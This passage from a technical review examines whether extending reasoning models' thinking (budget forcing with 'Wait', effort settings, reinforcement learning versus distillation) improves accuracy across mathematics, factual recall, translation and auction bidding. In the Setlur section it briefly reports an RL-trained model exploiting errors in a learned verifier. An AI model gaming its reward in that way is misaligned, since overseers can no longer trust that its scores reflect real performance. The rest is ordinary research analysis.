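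The team separately tested extending the models' thinking by repeatedly appending "Wait" within a limit of 2,048 tokens. This made little difference to any of the three models and sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Asked which artery stops a pair of fused kidneys from rising to their normal position in the embryo, one model correctly chose the inferior mesenteric artery. When forced to reconsider, it stated false anatomy and changed its answer. On another question, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 examples lacked the fact that a certain artery branches from the internal carotid, and it got the answer wrong despite writing the longest trace of the three. The other two models had this fact and answered after much less thinking.

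*MedFact* (2025) compared the 32-billion-parameter versions of s1.1 and m1 on finding errors in Chinese medical texts. Both started from the same Qwen model and learned from 1,000 R1 traces. s1.1 was substantially worse than the original Qwen model at locating errors, while m1 was better. *MedFact* attributes s1.1's poor result to a lack of medical knowledge, but the original model had no special medical training either. Fine-tuning on general reasoning traces more likely changed how the model approached the task.

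Budget forcing did not improve either model's results, and it made both models more likely to report errors in correct text. "Wait" may be especially unhelpful for this task because it suggests a mistake even when the text has none.

### Facts that thinking cannot supply

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested the role of knowledge more directly, with questions such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010. They appended "Wait" up to 12 times to three R1 distillations and two distilled Qwen3 models. Accuracy fluctuated on all three benchmarks but did not rise consistently.

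The number of wrong answers did change, because the prompt let the models decline to answer when they didn't know. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's share of wrong answers fell by more than 12 percentage points as its thinking grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens. This drop is weak evidence of better knowledge, because when the team compared no "Wait"s with two, 88.8% of the wrong answers that disappeared had become refusals.

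Longer thinking had the opposite effect on gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. The share of wrong answers on SimpleQA was 25 percentage points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at the lowest setting. In one trace, the model first wrote "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and ended up fairly sure of the date, which was wrong.

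Zhao and colleagues use information theory to explain why accuracy doesn't improve. For a given question, let A be the right answer, M the trained model, T the text it writes while thinking and R its final answer. Then

$$I(A;R) \le I(A;T) \le I(A;M),$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The model generates all of T from the question and what it has already learned, so T can't contain more information about the answer than the model does. If the answer is equally likely to be any of m candidates, the chance of an error is at least

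$$\Pr(R \ne A) \ge 1 - \frac{I(A;M) + \log 2}{\log m}.$$

If a model has no information about which of 1,000 candidates is correct, this bound is about 90%, however long the model thinks. A random guess would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

The argument applies to facts that the model hasn't learned and can't infer from others, but thinking can still help it retrieve or combine facts it has learned. GPT-5, another OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 20.1% on SimpleQA with minimal thinking and 41.4% with about 480 thinking tokens. Qwen3-8B gained nothing on SimpleQA, but its score rose from 8.3% to 17.0% on questions that required combining several facts. Neither comparison extended the thinking past its natural length.

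### Translation

In translation, a model often has to choose between several acceptable wordings and can't confirm its choice by calculation. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* tested six Qwen3 models and two Llama-based Cogito models, none of which had been trained to reason by fine-tuning on a small set of traces. Translation quality improved slightly when the thinking budget rose from zero to about 100 tokens, but in most cases hardly changed with larger budgets. The models usually stopped on their own at around 600 tokens, even with a budget of 2,000.

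The researchers then replaced each model's first attempt to stop with "wait", which added roughly 90 to 300 thinking tokens. Across two budgets and four measures of quality, only nine of the 64 scores rose. The losses were small. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B fell from 0.797 to 0.786 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, and from 91.8 to 91.6 out of 100 when Google's Gemini judged the translations against references. The 64 scores aren't independent, since each set of translations was scored four ways, but the losses appeared across both model families and nearly all sizes.

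Three other models, called DRT, were fine-tuned on long traces about translating similes and metaphors. On similar sentences, their translations improved steadily up to a budget of about 500 tokens, where the models began to stop by themselves. This suggests that their thinking was useful until they stopped, unlike most of the general models' thinking after the first 100 tokens. On whole literary documents, the DRT models used whatever budget they had, but their translations did not consistently improve.

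Extra thinking helped more reliably when a model revised a finished draft. Each Qwen3 model first translated the text without thinking and was then asked to improve its translation. For models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, revising without thinking produced translations similar to or worse than the draft, while a thinking budget of 500 or 1,000 tokens produced better ones. The smallest model's results were erratic, and the largest gained nothing from thinking during revision.

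These gains are relative to drafts written without thinking. Qwen3-8B averaged 91.7 on Gemini's reference-based scale when it translated without revising, on a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens, about as high as its revised drafts reached. Revision may therefore mostly recover what the model would have gained by thinking before it translated.

### Choosing a bid in an auction

Bidding is closer to mathematics, because the model can calculate the value of every option. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave models a menu of five or seven bids, each with an estimated chance of winning. If an item is worth v to the bidder and a bid b has an estimated chance p(b) of winning, the expected profit is

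$$p(b)\,(v-b).$$

For an item worth $100, a $60 bid with a 50% chance of winning has an expected profit of $20, while an $80 bid with an 85% chance has an expected profit of $17. A simple calculator can find the best bid, so any failure must come from the model's reasoning, the token limit or the way the researchers extract the answer.

The team tested six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, none of them a small-data model. It made each generate exactly 0, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 768 reasoning tokens and then asked for one letter. The main measure was how much of the gap to the calculator a budget of c tokens closed:

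$$\mathrm{GR}(c) = \frac{q(c)-q(0)}{q_{\text{calc}}-q(0)},$$

where q is the profit expected from the chosen bid as a share of the best available. The team estimated these profits from auctions it had held back. The table gives the percentage of the gap that each model closed in 648 decisions based on eBay prices.

| Model | 768 tokens, thinking left open | 768 tokens, thinking closed first | Natural stop, up to 4,096 tokens |
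|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 85 | 91 | 99 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 42 | 84 | 91 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72 | 72 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66 | 77 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72 | 86 | 100 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 65 | 70 | Not tested |

With 256 tokens or fewer, reasoning hardly improved the bids, since the models had too few tokens to evaluate the whole menu. Five models closed nearly all of the gap when they could stop on their own, typically after 1,000 to 1,400 tokens. The low scores at 768 tokens are therefore partly due to truncation, even though the task requires only a few multiplications.

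The difference between the first two columns comes from how the researchers asked for the answer. At first, they asked for a letter without inserting the end-of-thinking delimiter. Phi-4-mini-reasoning often worked out the right bid and then gave a different letter. When its trace stated a choice, that choice was right 94% of the time, but the letter was right only 55% of the time. Inserting the delimiter first raised the share of the gap that the model closed from 42% to 84%, with identical reasoning. Budget forcing as Muennighoff's team designed it includes the delimiter, but researchers who leave it out could mistake a problem with collecting answers for faulty reasoning.

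Some errors were the models' own. An automated check of the numbers in each trace showed that arithmetic mistakes caused little of the loss, except with Granite. More often, a model calculated the best bid's value correctly and then chose another bid. When the Qwen3 models and the R1 distillation answered incorrectly, they chose the highest bid on the menu 40% to 48% of the time, compared with about 18% expected from picking among the wrong options at random.

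Because the traces contained these values, the program could also flag answers that contradicted them. Replacing the flagged bids with the calculator's choice closed 84% to 100% of the gap at 768 tokens. This worked better than making Granite continue. Granite closed 72% of the gap when it stopped by itself, usually after about 560 tokens, and 65% when forced to reach 768. The uncertainty ranges of these two figures overlap, so the extra tokens may have done no harm, but they brought no visible benefit.

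### When continuing has something to work with

A puzzle experiment also suggests that extending a model's thinking helps most when the model can test a new attempt. *SkillFactory* (2025) applied budget forcing to three models: one trained only with reinforcement learning, one distilled from R1, and one first fine-tuned on rearranged samples of its own work. Each model could use up to 4,096 tokens, and was then prompted to try again with a limit of 8,192 tokens in total. On Countdown, where the model must reach a target number using arithmetic, the three models gained 1.2, 4.7 and 5.3 points. On Acronym, another puzzle, the changes ranged from -2.3 to +1.9 points. Some of the improvement came from breaking loops in which a model repeated the same thinking, so better checking can't account for all of it.

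However, "Wait" doesn't always help even when the steps can be checked. The multilingual word problems were easy to check, but s1.1 gained almost nothing from "Wait" on them, just as it gained almost nothing on AIME.

Training on traces that resemble the task improves performance, but it does not necessarily make forcing the model to think longer useful. Thinking helped the DRT models most on the kind of sentence they had trained on. After training on medical traces, m1 scored much higher than its starting model but gained little from being forced to continue thinking. Matching traces may even reduce the need for forced continuation by teaching the model to stop at a suitable point.

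When a model lacks a fact it needs, access to a source of information helps more than extra thinking time. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, also trained with reinforcement learning, on hard research questions with and without a search tool. With search, more test-time compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without it, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and increased the share of wrong answers by more than 10 points.

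## Whether this kind of scaling needs reinforcement learning

The s1 team presented its curve of accuracy against thinking tokens as a replication of o1's test-time scaling without reinforcement learning. In *It's Not That Simple*, Wu argues that the two curves have only their shape in common. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Extra compute at inference is worth having if it raises a model above the accuracy it already reaches without intervention.
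2. Budget forcing rarely does this for models trained by supervised distillation. Limits lower their accuracy, and "Wait" changes their answers in both directions.
3. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to think for longer, and its accuracy rises as it does so.
4. A supervised model under budget forcing therefore imitates the o1 curve without the improvement that makes it valuable.

Muennighoff and colleagues published before Wu, but their results suggest a reply to the first two premises. Extending s1-32B's thinking raised its AIME 2024 score by 6.7 points, and predictable control over compute is useful even if accuracy never rises above the level the model reaches when it stops on its own.

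The AIME gain is only two problems, so it is weak evidence. R1 distillations are a better counterexample to the second premise, because forced continuation raised their scores on grade-school problems by more than chance can explain. The premise mostly holds on contest mathematics.

### Growth during training and limits at inference

For the third premise, Wu compares two curves. In the first, accuracy and response length rise together as DeepSeek-R1-Zero is trained by reinforcement learning alone. In the second, s1-32B's accuracy rises as the maximum length increases.

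These curves measure different things. Let A(θ, B) be the accuracy of a model with parameters θ under a limit of B tokens, and let n(θ) be its natural length. If θ_k stands for the parameters after k training steps, the R1-Zero curve consists of the points

$$\big(n(\theta_k),\; A(\theta_k, \infty)\big), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$$

while the s1 curve consists of the points (B, A(θ, B)) for one fixed θ. Every point on the R1-Zero curve comes from a different version of the model. Training may have improved its reasoning at any length, so the curve can't show how much of the gain came from thinking longer. To find that out, someone would have to take the finished model and vary its thinking, as the s1 team did with s1-32B.

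OpenAI's o1 announcement included plots of accuracy against training compute and against test-time compute. "s1: Simple test-time scaling" aimed to reproduce the test-time curve, but Wu judges its result against a training curve.

Supervised distillation can also make length and accuracy grow together. In Wu's experiment, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct seldom wrote more than 1,024 tokens. Training it on s1K raised its output length to about 7,000 tokens and nearly doubled its score on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning may take this growth further, because the model keeps producing new attempts to learn from instead of imitating a fixed set of traces. The comparison in Wu's figure doesn't test whether it does.

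Wu also points out that o1-like models normally run with the longest output they support, where they perform best, whereas the s1 curve comes from lowering a limit. But this difference is in how researchers ran the models. s1-32B also performs about its best without a limit, and R1-Zero would presumably lose accuracy under a tight one, as all four models in Wu's truncation experiment did.

### A theorem about imitation and verification

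The first premise is also disputable, because under it only gains above a model's natural accuracy count. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) instead consider a training method to use compute well if it gives the best possible performance within a fixed budget. Someone limited to 1,000 tokens per question cares about accuracy at that limit, regardless of what the model could do with more.

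The team compares two kinds of method by this standard. Verifier-free methods, such as supervised distillation, imitate an expert's successful traces. Verifier-based methods use a signal about whether the model's own attempts are correct, either as a reward in training or to choose among answers at inference.

The theory scores a trace by how early it reaches the solution. With a budget of H tokens, the reward is

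$$r(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h,$$

where r_h is 0 until the trace τ contains the correct solution and 1 for every token from then on. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, a trace that finds the answer after 1,000 earns about 3,000, one that finds it after 3,900 earns about 100, and one that never finds it earns nothing.

The main result depends on four assumptions:

- The starting model is heterogeneous, which means that its traces for the same problem vary a lot in how quickly they succeed.
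- Its rewards are "anti-concentrated". For every problem, at least a fixed share c of its traces must beat its average reward by a set margin.
- The expert's behaviour stays statistically close to that of the starting model.
- The number of training examples, n, grows at least in proportion to the token budget.

Under these conditions, any verifier-free method can fall short of the best such expert by order H/√n, while a simple verifier-based method falls short by at most order H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the second shortfall stays constant but the first grows like √H, so quadrupling both the budget and the data doubles it. Roughly, the expert's traces all succeed but at very different speeds, and a verifier-free method has too few examples to work out which behaviour is worth copying, information that reward labels provide directly.

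The gap in the theorem is measured in tokens rather than accuracy. It grows as √H, but the largest possible reward is about H, so the gap becomes a smaller share of the maximum as H grows. The result therefore doesn't imply that a distilled model stops improving as its budget grows. Setlur and colleagues argue informally that closing the gap at large budgets requires solving more problems, not just solving the same ones faster. The bound for imitation is also a worst case over possible experts and rewards, so imitation on a particular dataset could do better.

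The s1 recipe does not fit the assumptions well. Its traces came from Gemini, and nothing kept them close to what Qwen would have written. Almost half of them had wrong answers. The recipe also used 1,000 examples regardless of the budget.

The guarantee for verification also weakens in proportion to 1/c. In the team's measurements on Llama models, c was about a quarter of the model's accuracy on a problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, c is about 0.0025 and the bound is about 400 times looser than at c = 1. The model can learn little from a reward on problems it almost never solves.

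### Verification without reinforcement learning

Setlur and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only in a toy task, where a small model had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens. As the budget grew, the supervised model fell further behind the expert, while the model trained with reinforcement learning nearly matched it. The latter's performance dropped slightly at the largest budgets, probably because the learned verifier became less accurate and the model exploited its errors. When the team made the starting model less heterogeneous, supervised training outperformed reinforcement learning.

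Reinforcement learning needed too much compute for the team's experiments on mathematics, so they sampled several answers from the starting model and used a trained verifier to pick the best. They compared this with supervised training on traces that joined several wrong solutions to a final correct one. With Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, the team reports that picking answers with a verifier used test-time compute eight times as efficiently as supervised training. Supervised training again did better on problems where the starting model's traces varied little.

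The test against s1 used the same approach. The team sampled short responses, of 512 tokens on MATH500 and 1,024 on AIME, and let a verifier choose among them. This beat s1 with budget forcing at the same total number of tokens. The test compares parallel sampling and a verifier with a single trace that is often cut short, and neither method involves reinforcement learning. A distilled model could also generate the samples. The result is therefore evidence for checking answers, but much weaker evidence that the model itself needs training by reward.

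### Training a model to fit its budget

Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage in teaching a model to plan for a stated length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, an R1 distillation (about 800,000 examples) that other researchers had already trained further by reinforcement learning. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,200 tokens" to each of 40,000 mathematics questions, drawing the number at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward for a response y was

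$$r = \mathbb{I}(\text{correct}) - \alpha\,|n_{\text{target}} - n_y|,$$

where n_y is the length of the response and α is 0.0003. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3, so a correct answer at the wrong length usually still beats a wrong answer at the right one. For training they used GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

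A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a maximum. Wrong answers get no reward. A correct answer exactly at the limit gets half the full reward, shorter correct answers get more, and longer ones get gradually less.

L1's random targets matter because they are unrelated to how hard the question is, so the model can get the full reward only by using the target in the prompt. The s1 variant trained with token limits had only one limit per question in training, and it did not follow the limits.

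At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the baseline that the paper calls S1. For that baseline, Aggarwal and Welleck applied budget forcing to the DeepScaleR model that L1 started from, not to s1-32B, so both models had been through reinforcement learning. The result shows that a model trained with reinforcement learning can also do badly when a program interrupts it, unless it was trained to finish in time.

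Accuracy rose more slowly with length for L1 than for budget forcing, with slopes of 0.24 and 0.37 against the logarithm of the token count. L1 was still more accurate at every budget. Its slope was lower because it lost much less accuracy at short budgets.

L1 doesn't meet Wu's standard either. L1-Max roughly matched a version of DeepScaleR trained with a 4,000-token context and no length instructions. The original DeepScaleR, trained with a 24,000-token context, still performed better when its thinking length wasn't limited. Aggarwal and Welleck expect that training L1 on longer contexts would close that gap, but they lacked the compute to try.

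It controls length well, but individual responses can miss the target by much more than the reported 3% error on mathematics. That figure compares the average length with the target, so responses that are too long offset those that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%, and further training reduced it to 10%. On general reasoning questions outside mathematics, the average error was 21%. Budget forcing is therefore still useful as a backstop.

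Supervised training can also teach some of this, as Fan's team showed with solutions of a few hundred tokens. Nobody has compared the two training methods on the same model at the lengths that contest problems require.

### Adding reinforcement learning to a small supervised set

Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025) test this most directly for small-data models in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 525 of the R1 traces used to train s1.1, each at most 10,000 tokens long. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 1,000 grade-school problems from GSM8K. The reward favoured correct answers that were shorter than average and penalised responses that didn't finish.

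For budget forcing, the program gave the model between one and 16 thinking steps of 256 tokens each, with "Wait" between them. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test set.

| Model | Unforced | Tokens | 1 step | 4 steps | 16 steps | Tokens at 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58 | 508 | 32 | 50 | 52 | 3,389 |
| Supervised | 67 | 5,158 | 32 | 54 | 62 | 4,128 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 65 | 669 | 43 | 65 | 67 | 2,681 |

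Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 9.2 points and cut tokens by 42%, averaged over all the forced settings. Without forcing, it left accuracy about the same and cut tokens by 87%. The model had learned to reach the same answers with far fewer tokens, which helps most when the token budget is small.

The supervised model's accuracy nearly doubles between one step and 16, but most of this gain is accuracy it had lost by being interrupted. At least three-quarters of its steps ended before it had given an answer, and its best forced score is five points below its unforced score. After reinforcement learning, the best forced score is two points above the unforced one, or about 26 more correct answers out of 1,319 questions. This gain is not much larger than the noise, and it took four times as many tokens.

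Tarunokusumo and Cunha also computed the s1 team's Scaling measure and concluded that the supervised model benefits most from each extra step, with a slope of 3.73 against 3.32. With steps of 128 tokens, the supervised model's slope is lower, at 3.68 against 5.84. The slope depends on where the budgets fall relative to the length each model needs, so it can't show which kind of training scales better.

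The source of the gain is also uncertain. The supervised traces were for hard competition questions, while the reinforcement learning used grade-school problems like those in the test, so some of the improvement may come from practice on that kind of problem. Fine-tuning a second copy of the model on short worked solutions to the same 1,000 questions would show how much the reward contributed.

*SkillFactory* gives mixed evidence on how reinforcement learning affects extension. On Countdown, a second attempt added 1.2 points for the model trained only with reinforcement learning, 4.7 for the model distilled from R1's traces for a few thousand puzzles, and 5.3 for the paper's own method, which fine-tunes on rearranged attempts and then applies reinforcement learning. The distilled model's low starting score of 7.1% suggests that it had no reinforcement learning.

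Over all six tasks, the order is reversed. The model trained only by reinforcement learning gained 2.1 points, the R1 distillation 1.2 and SkillFactory 1.0. Much of the difference comes from multiplication, where the model trained only by reinforcement learning gained 6.9 points and the distillation lost 0.7. *SkillFactory* attributes its own model's smaller gain on multiplication to the checks and retries the model already made unprompted. Forced continuation may therefore help most when training has not fully developed a useful habit, such as checking answers, regardless of the training method.

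The same paper shows that the two kinds of training can complement each other. It trained versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on puzzles with three numbers, then tested them on harder puzzles with four to six numbers.

| Supervised stage | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 15.8 |
| R1's traces | 11.7 | 21.2 |
| The model's own rearranged attempts | 2.8 | 25.1 |

Training on the rearranged attempts barely changed the model's accuracy at first, but it made the later reinforcement learning much more effective. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone didn't reliably think for long, and it tended to give short outputs on tasks it hadn't trained on. Wu's third premise describes what happened with R1-Zero, but reinforcement learning doesn't have this effect on every model and task.

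### When reinforcement learning removes the benefit

*Budget Internalization* provides the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning is not the source of test-time scaling. It trained Qwen3.5-4B, which could already reason at length, with GRPO on contest-style mathematics. Each training attempt was cut off at about 4,000 tokens. A correct answer completed within that limit earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0.

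On AIME, the trained model scored 34.8 points higher than the original when both had a 4,000-token limit, but 30.2 points lower when the limit was 64,000. These are averages over three training runs, and every run showed this reversal. At the higher limit, the trained model used only about 5,000 tokens on average, compared with 27,300 for the original.

The trained model led at 4,000 tokens partly because it finished in time. But even when the original model was forced to answer, it scored only 9.4%, about 26 points behind the trained model. The trained model had learned to solve problems in fewer tokens, as L1 had.

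Budget forcing, which made the trained model continue by adding "Wait" up to four times, added about 2,600 tokens per response. With the 64,000-token limit, accuracy didn't change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 points on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. A model trained with reinforcement learning had lost most of its ability to use extra compute on hard mathematics, and budget forcing didn't restore that ability.

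The loss was much smaller on other tasks. A version trained with an 8,000-token cap scored 2.2 points below the original on GPQA Diamond at the highest limit, while using 4,560 tokens instead of 11,150. On LiveCodeBench, it lost one point and used less than a quarter of the tokens. The trained model could well be the better choice for someone paying for those tasks.

The researchers found the same reversal in two other small models, Google's Gemma4-E2B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B. It also appeared when they trained on varied logic and reasoning puzzles instead of mathematics.

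### The training method or the lengths seen in training?

*Budget Internalization* includes experiments that change one part of the training at a time. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 combined, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. Every trained version had a cap of about 8,000 tokens.

| Reinforcement learning | 8,000-token limit | 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 78.8 |
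| Standard | 50.4 | 56.5 |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | 20.7 | 72.0 |
| Harder problems | 43.3 | 54.6 |
| Unfinished attempts ignored | 38.3 | 59.7 |
| Extra penalty near the cap | 44.2 | 50.0 |
| Answers forced at the cap | 7.0 | 77.2 |
| Strong pull towards the original model | 32.4 | 70.1 |

The choice of training problems made a large difference. The original model failed to finish within 8,000 tokens on 24% of the GSM8K questions, 79% of the standard ones and 99% of the harder ones. After training on GSM8K, where most attempts finished, the model kept nearly all of its accuracy at 64,000 tokens. Training on the standard and harder sets gave about equally bad results, so the damage doesn't keep growing with the share of unfinished attempts.

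The results also depended on how the reward treated unfinished attempts. An extra penalty for approaching the cap made the loss worse. Forcing an answer at the cap and rewarding it if correct almost removed the loss, but also removed the gain at 8,000 tokens. Changing the algorithm's adjustment for response length, which some researchers suspect favours short answers, had almost no effect.

Supervised training caused similar damage when the researchers trained on cut traces with forced answers, but none when the traces had ended naturally. Reinforcement learning also largely avoided the damage when its examples were complete. The lengths that training rewards and the way those traces end therefore seem to affect a model's behavior above the training cap more than the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning does.

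Forced answers were harmful in supervised training but not in reinforcement learning, probably because the supervised model was trained to imitate the inserted delimiter and so learned to produce it itself. In reinforcement learning, the program supplied the delimiter, so the model may never have learned to stop there.

The method does matter below the cap. Standard reinforcement learning raised accuracy at 8,000 tokens by more than 41 points, while fine-tuning on the model's own naturally short solutions slightly lowered it. None of the variations kept both the full gain at 8,000 tokens and the original accuracy at 64,000.

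These experiments can't show whether reinforcement learning is needed to create long reasoning, because Qwen3.5-4B already produced it. Most of the variations were also trained only once, and the confidence intervals are often around ±10 points. *Budget Internalization* cites evidence that reinforcement learning that encourages exploration can help a model benefit from more compute than it had in training. Reinforcement learning can therefore extend test-time scaling or remove it, depending on what it rewards.

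### Effort settings in current models

Developers increasingly let users choose how much a model thinks. According to *Budget Internalization*, recent models with a reasoning-effort setting include Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, both from 2026. The thinking budget that Alibaba introduced with Qwen3 cuts the trace off at a chosen number of tokens. With an effort setting, the model instead has to plan for more or less thinking from the start, so it must have learned what the setting means.

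*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Korean company Naver taught its model to control how long it thinks. After the usual reinforcement learning, Naver trained the model further with L1's two rewards. Each prompt stated a maximum of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens, chosen at random. Naver rewarded the model for matching the stated length for about 300 training steps, and for staying below it for another 100.

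*Budget Internalization* suggests that training on several stated budgets might also prevent the loss that comes from a single fixed cap, but it tested only prompts that always stated the same budget. One version trained with a 16,000-token cap and a matching sentence in every prompt. When it was then allowed 64,000 tokens, the sentence shortened its average response from 10,600 tokens to 9,300 and lowered its AIME accuracy from 65.0% to 59.4%. Because the number never varied in training, the training did not teach the model what a different number would mean.
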